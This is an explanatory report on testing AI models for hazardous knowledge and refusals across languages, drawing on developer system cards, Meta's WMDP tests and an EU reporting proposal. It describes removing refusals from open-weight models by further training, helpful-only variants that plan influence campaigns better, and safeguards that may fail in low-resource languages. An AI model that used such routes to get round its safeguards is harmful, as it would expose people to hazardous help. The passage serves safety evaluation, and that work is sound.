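Outsiders who want to test an open-weight model without refusals usually have to remove the refusals with further training. Meta chose not to do this in its own assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it plans to try it in future. The further training can also damage the model, which may have happened to the modified copies that Yoon and colleagues used. A version saved before safety training avoids that risk, but only the developer has one.

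A model can decline a question because it is unsure or because the subject is sensitive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, within the margin of error. An evaluator who counted only correct answers would conclude that the newer model knew more, but part of the increase may come from guessing more often. A knowledge test in several languages therefore needs at least four categories: correct, incorrect, unsure and refused.

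### What developers report

Anthropic has published tests of general knowledge and refusals in languages other than English. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language and reports multilingual results on GMMLU, the translated exam questions of Global-MMLU, and MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages. These results can show how much general accuracy falls outside English, but not whether a model holds hazardous facts that it states only in another language, because neither set was built to find them.

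*Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports refusal tests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between the languages, and refused 0.06% of harmless ones. None of the seven is low-resource by the usual threshold of 0.1% of Common Crawl, so the result doesn't show whether safeguards hold equally well in languages such as Swahili or Yoruba.

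Anthropic also uses model versions with and without safety training. It says that its results come from the final versions unless it specifies otherwise, and that outside evaluators may test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in one test, a helpful-only variant outperformed Claude Opus 5 at planning and running simulated influence campaigns. A developer with a helpful-only variant could use it to run a paired test of hazardous knowledge in two languages without refusals affecting either score.

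Meta describes the setup of its hazardous-knowledge tests in detail, including the sampling settings, maximum answer length and system prompts, but the main text of its report does not name the language of the tests. Readers will probably assume English, because WMDP's original questions are in English. Meta's main conclusion is that its Code World Model does no better on these tests than three open-weight models that are already available. An English-only test would support that conclusion well if it understated the knowledge of all four models equally, but it would make Code World Model look too safe if it missed more of that model's knowledge than of the others'.

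Kanepajs and colleagues proposed that the EU require developers of the most capable models to report multilingual capabilities, starting with its 24 official languages. They advised against requiring a particular score because no set of multilingual tests had been agreed on. Such reports would help people choose a model for their own language. They would be less useful for finding hidden technical knowledge, since the 24 languages do not include Russian, Chinese or Japanese, which all have large scientific literatures.
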